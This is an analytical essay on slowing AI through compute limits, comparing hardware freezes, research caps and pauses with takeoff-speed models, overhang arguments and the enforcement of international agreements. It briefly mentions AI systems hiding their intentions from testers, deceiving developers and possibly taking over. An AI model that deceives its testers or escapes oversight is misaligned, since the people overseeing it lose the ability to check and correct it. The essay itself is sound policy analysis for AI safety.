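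In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute. He is much more doubtful about decades, mainly because better algorithms make whatever compute escapes a restriction "increasingly potent". If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth catches up in about four and a half years.

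Under a hardware freeze, unlike a full pause, law-abiding companies can use better algorithms too, so a smuggler with a tenth of their chips stays behind them. But the smuggler still gets more capable every year and would eventually be able to build something dangerous.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives several estimates of how such an agreement might fail. One member of the Plan A team puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or significantly degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. If the risk were the same every year, a nine-year agreement would have a 54 percent chance of lasting. Another member thinks a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The essay itself puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the official ones, or comes close enough to force them to react, at around 20 percent. These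 estimates are for Plan A, which lets the supply of chips keep growing under inspection. A freeze would give companies and governments more reason to leave, since they would be giving up those chips too.

The same author argues that governments in a cooperative slowdown should want more chips. Inspectors can watch and defend a data center, whereas a new algorithm can leak to a secret project. Extra compute also lets companies choose safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping models reasoning in readable text instead of in streams of numbers that nobody can follow. A hardware freeze would instead push companies to get as much as possible out of each chip.

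Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* tentatively takes the opposite side. It proposes banning new compute and new chip factories, and letting AI advance slowly through better software. Its main worry is what a vast stock of chips would do if the agreement collapsed. The essay also argues that a mistaken freeze is easier to correct than a mistaken buildup, because governments can add chips later but would have to destroy data centers and factories to reverse a buildup. That is a good reason to begin with a freeze even if one is unsure which approach is safer, provided the AI companies can keep their new algorithms from leaking.

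### The debate over whether chip production matters at all

In a 2025 post on an online forum, a writer argued that policy on chip production matters little whether takeoff is fast or slow. The post was about which country has the chips, and didn't propose slowing AI everywhere. If takeoff is fast, the writer reasoned, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies on chip factories and power plants take effect over a decade and would make no difference before 2028.

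The author's example of gradual progress was AI adding one to five percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030. At that speed, the technology would spread around the world long before faster growth gave any country a decisive lead. Chips would go wherever they earned the most money. The author compared a ban to a large tax, which raises the price but doesn't stop the trade. People will smuggle chips as long as it's very profitable, and companies that can't buy them can rent them through others. The countries that use AI most would then gain most from it, whoever makes the hardware.

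Two commenters who had studied chip policy disagreed with the post. One objected that it considered only the extremes. Chip controls could matter a great deal if takeoff came between 2025 and 2035, since China was unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing before then. The controls could also work even if some chips got through. A country with ten times as much compute could run ten times as many AI workers, even if its rival had equally good models. Similarly, sanctions had not stopped Russia from selling oil, but Russia was getting $15 to $20 a barrel less than the benchmark price.

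The other commenter pointed out that the post had mixed up different kinds of controls. Controls on finished chips affect AI within a year or two, while controls on chipmaking machines take several years. The commenter also thought chips were easier to control than oil. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for data-center AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML made all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

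The post's author conceded much of the argument. Chips are less interchangeable than the post had assumed, partly because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for hidden back doors. Renting compute abroad was also harder than the author had thought, and US restrictions did keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of it. In a note added to the post, the author accepted that export controls on chips would probably matter, but was still not convinced that policy on chip production would. If takeoff begins in 2029 or 2030, a policy that starts to yield extra chips in 2030 is too late. The author also still worried that a fight over hardware would make it harder for countries to cooperate on preventing loss of control.

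The post's case against controls in a slow takeoff is much weaker against a worldwide limit. Smuggling moves chips from one country to another, which defeats an embargo but doesn't add to the world's total. A worldwide limit fails if somebody builds a separate chip industry, and a slow takeoff gives them more time to do it. The post's author thought that intense Chinese investment could make progress toward this within a decade. A commenter replied that SMEE, a Chinese company founded 23 years earlier to make chip-printing machines, still had almost no share of the market, and the author conceded that the commenter knew more about chip manufacturing. Which of them is right matters a lot if the takeoff lasts ten years, but not if it lasts two.

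### The 2026 call for a moratorium, and what a long limit costs

In early 2026 a technology executive called for a halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for data centers. Models that anyone can download were three to 15 months behind the best private ones, depending on the measure, so even perfect safety work inside the leading companies would protect the world only until the downloadable models caught up. Limits on how people use compute seemed impossible to verify. Like Gwern in 2012, the executive wanted to target chip factories instead, because they are hard to hide. An advanced factory now costs more than $20 billion and depends on machines from a single company.

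The executive expected the halt to cost trillions of dollars and to disrupt weather modeling and medical imaging as well as AI, and argued that waiting would raise the cost. Stopping in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. By early 2026, seven technology companies with large investments in AI made up 34 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the executive is right, every year of a slow takeoff makes a halt harder to start. One commenter doubted this because the public was increasingly worried about wages. Stopping could well become politically easier even as it becomes more expensive.

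The blogger felipecalerof wants the option of slowing AI but leaves limits on chip factories out of the plan because the collateral damage "would be overwhelming". The blogger also opposes a ban on new data centers because it would slow the spread of ordinary AI that poses little danger, along with specialized systems like AlphaFold. The plan would instead cap the compute each company uses for its own research and development, and tax heavy use just below the cap.

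A freeze wouldn't take away the AI that people already have. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, includes the claim that AI frozen at its present level would still change society over 20 years as much as the internet did. In a slow takeoff, most of the early losses from a freeze would therefore come from delayed improvements. These losses grow as the freeze goes on, because the AI people have falls further behind the AI they would have had without it.

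A long limit could also put too much power in the hands of whoever enforces it. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, mainly objects that whoever controlled the world's compute might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society, which could be worse than human extinction. A government can control uranium, to which supporters of strict controls often compare chips, without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are harder to police because they have countless legitimate uses, and thedavidsj spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous ones without invading everybody's privacy, but didn't find one. thedavidsj still supports some export controls and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

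This objection applies much more to a limit on use than to a limit on production. A government that stops factories from making chips doesn't need to know what anyone is computing. But the difference shrinks as the limit goes on, because better algorithms make the existing chips more dangerous and give the government more reason to watch them. Astral Codex Ten defends chip regulation against the charge that it requires a surveillance state, but accepts that the fallback limits on consumer chips might become necessary if production grew enough, which is unlikely in a two-year takeoff.

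Carlsmith also counts concentrated power among his main worries about restraining AI. He is fairly relaxed about it within one country, where a regulator could oversee AI without building or owning it, as the agency that certifies aircraft does with planes. There is no equally neutral body between the United States and China. Each would suspect international inspectors of passing its secrets to the other, which creates pressure to merge the rival projects. He finds the surveillance needed to stop secret algorithmic research "much scarier" than anything needed to control chips. A freeze of two or three years might be possible without that surveillance, but a ten-year freeze probably wouldn't be.

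Governments might also never agree to end the limit. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that companies required to prove their systems safe might fail for decades or even centuries, because an AI could hide its intentions from testers. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-certainty, since other dangers continue in the meantime.

### Time for warning signs and laws

Governments seldom pass a major law in three months, let alone negotiate a treaty. In a five-year takeoff, they could spend three years arguing and still gain two and a half years from a freeze. Each year of argument would shorten the delay from a freeze by about 15 months. But governments could use that year to learn whether AI systems were deceiving their developers, whether unemployment was rising, and how much of companies' compute was going to automated research.

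Carlsmith thinks people who dismiss international limits pay too much attention to present politics. He argues that as AI transforms the world, evidence of danger will become more direct and support for strong measures could grow quickly. He repeats an example from the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who note that the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War once they took the threat seriously.

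He also disputes the common belief that rival countries will always race. Suppose each country thinks that building superintelligence first carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, that letting the other build it first carries a 60 percent risk, and that the risk would be 10 percent if both went slowly. If the other is racing, it makes sense to race too. But if the other is going slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and a government that believed these numbers would probably go slowly as well. Each country needs assurance about what the other is doing, and a slow takeoff gives them time to arrange inspections. If one of the governments doesn't believe AI is dangerous, more time will help only if the evidence changes its mind.

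Imposing a limit too early has disadvantages. felipecalerof argues that nobody knows in advance when the critical window will open, and that an absolute pause prevents people from finding out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a premature slowdown can use up the political support for a later one. Both points are reasons to prepare a limit in advance and impose it when evidence shows it is needed. The blogger suggests automatic triggers, because central authorities may be too slow to react, but acknowledges the worry that a government with this power will use it even when it isn't the best tool.

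In the five-year example, a law that started the freeze on the first day of takeoff instead of a year later would add about 15 months. In the three-month takeoff, the same law would add 18 days, and without it the freeze would add no time.

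## The argument that a limit could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one

The delays worked out so far assume that chips go back to accumulating at their old rate when a limit ends. Some critics of a pause expect something worse: developers would return to work with years of unused computing power and rush through stages that a slow takeoff would have spread out. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can train with far more compute when it ends than they could before. Shulman and Sandberg feared a similar surplus from a late breakthrough rather than from a law.

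### How big the backlog could get

In an online debate about pausing, one commenter calculated that after a three-year pause the largest training run could use 32,000 times more effective compute. The commenter assumed that three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would contribute a factor of 64. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and the amount companies were willing to spend would double every year, contributing a factor of eight.

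The jump would probably be much smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year and that algorithms improve about threefold a year. With the commenter's figure for spending, three years of growth at these rates comes to a factor of about 475, which is still a large increase to release at once.

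The amount of lost time developers could recover depends on how long takeoff would otherwise last. The table applies the research equation in Gan's model to a one-year pause on capability research that begins on the first day of takeoff. The company's compute keeps doubling every six months, so it has four times as much when the pause ends. In the model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

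| Takeoff without a pause | Takeoff after a one-year pause | How much later takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 months | 10.6 months |
| 18 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 weeks |

In the five-year takeoff, a one-year pause achieves almost nothing, because developers would have done most of their research with chips that arrived late in the takeoff and so lose little by missing the first year. A five-year pause would shorten the same takeoff to about a year, and takeoff would end only a year later than without a pause.

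Those results assume that compute grows a thousandfold in five years, which is probably too fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If compute doubled once a year, the one-year pause would still delay the end of the five-year takeoff by only about two and a half months.

If chip deliveries also stopped during the pause and then resumed at their old rate, all three takeoffs would end a full year later. So the overhang objection is strongest against a pause that lets chips pile up, and it gets stronger as takeoff gets slower.

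Gan uses the same growth in compute to argue that waiting can help. A company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company that does this after a period of pure safety research has an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure depends on an assumed productivity for safety research, which nobody has measured. But the example shows that a backlog of chips speeds up takeoff only if companies are allowed to use it for capability research.

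### What builds up under each restriction

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't limit chip production, and companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers. Even a halt like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would keep today's AI applications available, and running them takes chips. The supply of chips can also grow without demand from AI companies. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT's release, mostly for video games, and the same kind of chip could easily be used to train language models.

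A halt to chip production doesn't create a backlog of chips. Engineers might improve their designs in the meantime, but factories would still have to make the new chips before anyone could train on them. One participant in the debate about pausing favored limits on factories because the owners of a large factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost time the way programmers might. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, notes that the objection clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive.

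Algorithmic progress is harder to hold back. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could still have developed under either a cap on the operations in a training run or a cap on the hardware a developer may own. Doubling either cap would have changed that number relatively little, and the paper concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

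But a hardware freeze wouldn't necessarily build up a backlog of unused methods to release when it ended, because companies could use each new method on their existing chips as soon as somebody found it. AI would keep improving, but more slowly. A ban on capability research could create a backlog, because ideas from academics, hobbyists or secret projects could accumulate while law-abiding companies were unable to use them.

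The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made much the same distinction between restrictions in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* in October 2023. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause on frontier AI would significantly reduce the risk, and wanted it to include a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no pause on new hardware, because it could lead to "faster catch-up growth in a later period with more hardware" and drive AI development to countries with laxer rules. He also thought the global pause would have major downsides and was unlikely to happen without much clearer evidence of danger.

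Another participant in the 2023 debate would have welcomed a moratorium on larger training runs even without limits on hardware. The participant thought, with very low confidence, that it would show other governments how seriously one country took the threat, which might lead to stronger enforcement at home and abroad and to better protective measures generally. But if limits on hardware never followed, the moratorium would be the kind of pause that achieves least in a slow takeoff.

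### Catching up or merely resuming

Suppose a leading company stops training larger models for two years and then starts again. Stein-Perlman says it might quickly catch up to where it would have been, or it might resume at its old rate and stay two years behind. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

It would help to know how good a model developers could have made in 2018 with the compute that trained GPT-4. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing, and a company with a large stock of chips could catch up fast. If it would have been much worse, developers also need what they learn from each generation of models, which chips alone won't replace.

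Stein-Perlman also points out that AI progress leads to more AI progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers are less likely to catch up fully afterwards. Gan's equation includes AI's help with research but not its effects on money or talent, so the table may overstate how much time developers regain.

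One essay, drafted in August 2023, goes further and predicts that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs, including chip research, new factories and people entering the field. It takes the chip shortage at the time as a sign that manufacturers were cautious about expanding even in a boom. Commenters thought the shortage showed only how quickly anyone can add manufacturing capacity, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. One estimated that if governments paused only the largest training runs, about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain. The commenters have the better case about chips, since companies can profit from today's models for years without training larger ones. The essay is more persuasive about a pause that also stops new hardware.

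The essay's main point is that people confuse two claims about overhang: that catch-up growth makes a pause less useful than it looks, and that it makes a pause worse than doing nothing. The second is much harder to show. If dangerous AI would have arrived during the pause, the pause has delayed it, whatever happens afterwards. A pause does net harm only if developers use up the backlog much faster than takeoff would have unfolded without it. Someone who expects takeoff to last only a year or two would have to believe that developers could use up the backlog in a few months, which the author doubts.

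The table shows that a pause is less likely to help when takeoff is slower. A one-year pause before the three-month takeoff gives people 12 months with early AI systems but shortens the takeoff by about six weeks. It does net harm only if a month of takeoff is worth more than eight months of pause. This break-even ratio falls to about 1.8 in the 18-month takeoff and 1.05 in the five-year takeoff, where the pause does harm if a month of takeoff is worth more than 5% more than a month of pause.

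Most people in this debate think time during takeoff is more valuable for alignment research than time before it, because researchers would be working with stronger models. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. Another guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable as time before it. If both are right, a pause that doesn't limit chip production is harmful. There is little evidence for either number, but it is easy to believe that time during takeoff is more than 1.05 times as valuable.

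### How the limit ends

Stein-Perlman notes that a backlog, which would let companies scale up quickly, matters only if the cap on training ends or somebody evades it. The cap might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in alarm at a rival's progress. As chips accumulate, it also becomes harder to monitor every training run above a given size. In an extreme case, the cap would hold until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous AI, and then nobody could enforce it.

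Governments could reduce the jump by lifting the cap gradually. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling that rises over time, or safety audits of training runs, instead of one that simply ends. Christiano mentions limiting how fast the effective compute of frontier models may grow. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, so this is stricter than the same limit on physical compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the law allows effective compute to triple each year, the physical compute in the largest run can't grow. At that rate of improvement, the ceiling on physical compute would have to fall by two thirds every year to hold effective compute constant.

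In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith also expects limits on compute to tighten as algorithms improve. He warns against imagining restraint as a single pause that ends suddenly, with the race resuming unchanged. He would prefer rules that require developers, at each new level of AI, to prove that the next step is safe before they take it. Such rules would keep companies from using the whole backlog at once, but they wouldn't help if the agreement collapsed. A limit on chip production would offer some protection even then, because the extra chips wouldn't exist.

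### Whether racing now would slow takeoff later

Some people conclude from the overhang objection that AI companies should move faster. They reason that if developers always use nearly all the compute they can get, no stock of unused compute builds up that could suddenly be put to use. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* prefers short timelines partly because it considers them more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that a leading company might be right to use up the available overhang even though this brings AGI closer.

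In *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) argues that racing now can slow a later takeoff only if dangerous AI arrives after the leading company has reached the most it is willing to spend on a training run. At present, training runs grow partly because companies spend more on each one. Once spending reaches its ceiling, runs will grow mainly as chips get cheaper. If dangerous AI arrives while spending is still rising, developers can scale up quickly anyway, and racing mostly brings takeoff forward.

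Spending doesn't seem to have reached its ceiling. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute. On the existing trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 if larger projects take longer to build. If AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, as some forecasters expect, takeoff will start while companies can still spend much more, and Gloor's condition for racing won't be met. Spending might reach the ceiling partway through a takeoff that began in 2027 and lasted eight years, but racing at the start would still leave safety researchers less time.

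Gloor acknowledges a more modest case for racing. Someone could accept that racing is disastrous if dangerous AI comes soon, but think it helps enough in other cases to make up for this. If a company had spent billions to train GPT-3 many years early, AI would now be more advanced, but alignment researchers would have had a good model to study for much longer. Gloor sees some merit in this but still prefers to slow down, because slowing too late can't be undone, while slowing too early might turn out fine. Even perfect limits on compute wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so governments can't wait until the danger is obvious and then hold AI at that point.

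*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model to reach a similar conclusion about racing. In the model, takeoff starts when spending, hardware and software together reach a fixed level of capability. If companies spend more early on, takeoff starts with less advanced software, which leaves more improvements to find quickly. It also starts on a bigger cluster, which can run more AI researchers to find them. When companies used up their room to increase spending three times as fast before takeoff, peak growth in effective compute rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Raising spending early made no difference if it would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

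The author spent 33 hours on the model and describes its numbers as illustrative, so 52 orders of magnitude a year is certainly not a forecast. The more useful part is the reasoning about direction, which suggests that pausing software research could speed up takeoff. Limiting chips while letting software improve would slow it, since takeoff would begin with fewer chips and fewer easy software gains left. A commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although it doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. If so, waiting increases the overhang unless a limit on chip production stops that growth.

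### The dispute over Sam Altman's chip plans

In February 2024, a year after *Planning for AGI and beyond* appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* expressed doubt that he would raise that much, but noted that even 1 percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. It argued that the plan was hard to reconcile with Altman's worry about overhang. Many people in AI safety think a larger supply of compute makes takeoff both earlier and faster, because developers have more chips to put into each improvement.

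In the discussion that followed, one commenter argued that Altman's plan would make a slow takeoff more likely. Another contrasted the plan with a world where nobody invests in AI for 20 years while computing becomes 256 times cheaper. In that world, seven trillion dollars' worth of chips would end up costing about $27 billion, and whoever discovered how to build AGI could use them all immediately. Under Altman's plan, developers would use new chips for AI right away and learn from each increase in scale. The second commenter estimated that the world might add chips for about 1.8 million human-level AIs a year, which is fast but not an overnight explosion, and agreed that the plan would still speed up takeoff.

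A critic of the plan replied that if everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years, AI would arrive 20 years later, but takeoff would be no faster, because no chips would have accumulated. Delay creates an overhang only when something useful builds up, and a plan to build far more chip factories adds to the buildup. The critic also doubted the defender's assumption that the chips would all be specialized for today's AI, because factory owners make whatever sells, and more factories would make flexible chips cheaper too.

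The critic is right about the effect of the chips themselves. If compute is what holds takeoff back, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should want fewer chips when it begins. Altman could consistently favor both early AI and a limited supply of chips, but increasing that supply undermines his argument. OpenAI has since moved further into hardware. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* reports the first performance results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run finished models. More efficient chips of this kind would let a company run more copies of an AI researcher on the same electricity.

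*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead to avoid an overhang "suicidal". It argues that using every available chip wouldn't keep takeoff gradual, because an AI that needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover how to run a thousand smarter AIs on the same hardware. A modern data center uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI has plenty of room to become more efficient. And if it is training that needs so many chips, those chips can run copies of the new model once training ends.

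The supplement also argues that building AIs sooner does nothing by itself to make them care about what their developers want, and it calls Altman's argument an excuse, shown to be "hollow" by his pursuit of more hardware. His conduct is good evidence that overhang wasn't his main concern, but it doesn't make the argument false. The point about efficiency is a stronger objection. If the first AIs that do AI research can quickly reduce the compute they need, companies will have a large overhang however hard they race, and a limit on new chips could shrink that overhang only if the limit began well before takeoff.

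## What simulation models show

Simulation models track month by month how better AI and a growing supply of chips speed up research, which the constant-rate formula used earlier does not do. Their results suggest that a hardware freeze is more valuable in a longer takeoff, and that its value rises much faster with takeoff length than the formula implies. How much faster depends on a few unmeasured inputs, especially how strongly research responds to extra compute.

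### Davidson's early model

Tom Davidson built an early simulation of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in 2023. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he treats capability as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the model's inputs online. Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human work to doing all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected clearly superhuman AI within another year.

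In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, chips speed up research and also determine how many copies of a finished AI can work at once. The report gives the example of an AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough chips to run one copy. Those tasks don't count as automated until there are enough copies to replace everyone who does them. A limit on chips could therefore lengthen takeoff, as Davidson measures it, even after somebody has trained an AI that can do the tasks. Later simulation models mostly measure takeoff by what the best AI can do, so they leave out the effect of chips on the number of copies.

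### Gan's equation for progress

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same model of takeoff that earlier gave the effects of a one-year pause. One equation drives it:

speed of progress = research productivity of the current AI × √(compute used for research)

Given the same compute, the AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as the AI at the beginning. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Half of the progress in the 18-month takeoff therefore happens in the last three months.

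Almost none of these numbers are measurements. Gan took three of them from the AI Futures Project: the length of takeoff, the 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, and the one year China would need to catch up if the United States halted. The AI Futures Project called itself highly uncertain about takeoff speeds. Gan assumed the square root, the tenfold gain in productivity and the growth of compute. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause reduces the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model is useful for working out what follows from such assumptions, but not for checking whether they are right.

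### How long takeoff lasts if chips stop arriving

The following calculation isn't Gan's, but it uses only Gan's equation. Take as a unit the research that a company could do in one month with the compute it has on the first day of takeoff. Its research capacity doubles every year, so it gets through more than one unit in each later month. Over a takeoff of T months, the number of units is:

(e^(γT) − 1) / γ, where γ = ln 2 / 12

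Here γ is the growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058 a month. If compute froze on the first day, the company would do one unit a month from then on, so the same expression gives the new length of the takeoff in months. A three-month takeoff would last 3.3 months, an 18-month takeoff 31.7 months, and a 36-month takeoff 121 months, or about ten years.

No real freeze would take effect on the first day. If it stops the growth of compute after 12 months, the three-month takeoff is already over. The 18-month takeoff has six months left, which contain 7.2 months of work at the pace reached in month 12, so the freeze adds 1.2 months. The 36-month takeoff has 24 months left, which contain 52 months of work at that pace, so the freeze adds 28 months. Doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months makes the delay 24 times as long.

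The delay grows so quickly because a long takeoff depends on chips that arrive late in it. Over 36 months, compute grows 64-fold and research capacity eightfold, and 69 of the 121 units of research are done in the last year. A freeze removes the compute that would have done that work. In a three-month takeoff, compute grows by only 41 percent, so a freeze removes little.

For a given T, these results don't depend on how much AI speeds up research. In Gan's equation, that help depends only on how capable the AI is, so it arrives at the same stage of progress with or without a freeze. A freeze would therefore delay two 18-month takeoffs equally, even if self-improvement drove one much more than the other. This holds only if the square root stays valid throughout. If very capable AIs needed fewer experiments, the late chips would matter less and the delay would shrink.

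The results depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If it grew only 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, a freeze that works after 12 months would add about a year, rather than 28 months, to the 36-month takeoff, and less than three weeks to the 18-month one. Gan's numbers give absurd results for takeoffs longer than three years. A five-year takeoff with compute frozen from the first day would last 45 years, because the formula implies that finishing in five years required a thousandfold increase in compute. With 2.2-fold annual growth, it would last just under 16 years.

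The square root could also understate the effect of compute. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, compared with 3.2 times under a square root. With the stronger effect, the freeze that takes effect after a year adds 50 months to the 36-month takeoff. In an online post, a modeller who adapted the AI Futures Project's simulation found that a tenfold cut in research compute would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Many earlier models, including Davidson's, left out the retraining that a new algorithm requires, so they understate how much such a cut would hinder developers.

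*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes progress depend even more strongly on chips. It measures progress by the time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a complete freeze would eventually stop progress. In Gan's equation, by contrast, progress continues and even accelerates on the existing chips. The paper tested its theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that larger training runs gave longer time horizons in the way it predicted. This is evidence about the effect of training compute, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress would stop without more compute.

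### Moving installed compute away from research

A government that doesn't want to wait for a freeze to work can limit how companies use the chips they already have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes doing this in two steps. Companies would first log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent for customers. The second step would move chips from capability research to customers and safety research.

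Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The early start fits Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something that lasts longer.

Under Gan's equation, such a cap can delay takeoff by at most 12.6 months, however slow the takeoff. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3 and slows research to just under half its speed. But the company's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. After 12.6 months, 15 percent of the larger stock is as much as 64 percent of the original one, and the company can follow its old path from there. If compute grew by a factor of 2.2 a year, the maximum delay would be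 22 months. The table compares the cap with a hardware freeze, using the same equation and counting from the first day of takeoff.

| Takeoff at full speed | Delay from a freeze that works at once | Delay from a freeze that works after 12 months | Delay from a 15 percent cap on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | None | 2.7 months |
| 18 months | 13.7 months | 1.2 months | 9.1 months |
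| 36 months | 85 months | 28 months | 11.4 months |

In a fast takeoff, the cap nearly doubles the available time and the freeze adds almost none. In a slow takeoff, the delay from the cap reaches its maximum, while the freeze keeps adding time. The two also strengthen each other, because growth in chips weakens the cap. If both applied from the first day of an 18-month takeoff, they would delay its end by 47 months, about twice the sum of their separate effects.

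The cap and the freeze also add time at different stages. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed research share adds most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have the time late, when the danger is greater and AIs can help more with safety. In the 18-month takeoff, the second half of the progress takes 2.9 months at full speed. The cap lengthens this to 3.6 months, and an immediate freeze to 7.6 months.

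Slowing the late stages of development can increase risk if only one country does it. Gan simulated several domestic rules with a foreign rival racing at full speed. A monthly ceiling on risk, which slows development most near the end, raised the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the rival caught up while both countries had highly capable AI. Reserving 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety spread the delay more evenly and reduced the probability to 41 percent. Gan didn't simulate a hardware freeze in one country. Such a freeze would also slow the late stages most, so it would presumably carry some of the same risk, whereas a worldwide freeze would slow the rival too.

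*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways to get more compute for safety research, taking it from capability research or taking it from customers. In its model, taking it from customers, mostly early in takeoff, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing when any new capability arrives. That result is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The comparison depends on how much protection safety research provides, which is the model's least certain number, and it covers rules that limit how much customers lose.

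Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed another rule, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. It would not change the number of chips or how they are divided. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about one month. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

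### How long countries can police a pause while chips accumulate

Two countries could also agree to stop capability research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long such a pause could last if both can cheat. In the model, the weaker country starts six months behind. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and the rest from its own research. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

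The gap between the two countries' AIs stays the same during the research pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and closes the gap sooner. The weaker country could catch up in 8.6 months if it starts a secret program one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it starts after two years. To stay ahead, the leader has to discover the program and restart its own research within that time.

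Gan then asks whether inspections could deter cheating without costing the countries more than they gain from cooperating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. If a cheater is caught in time, both countries race. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32 percent chance of finding the program in time. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to search harder to keep that chance, which raises the cost. The cost exceeds the gain from cooperating when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Cooperation remains possible until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much.

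Halving the cost would probably extend cooperation further. From month 31.8 of Gan's proposed 36-month pause, a cheater couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies.

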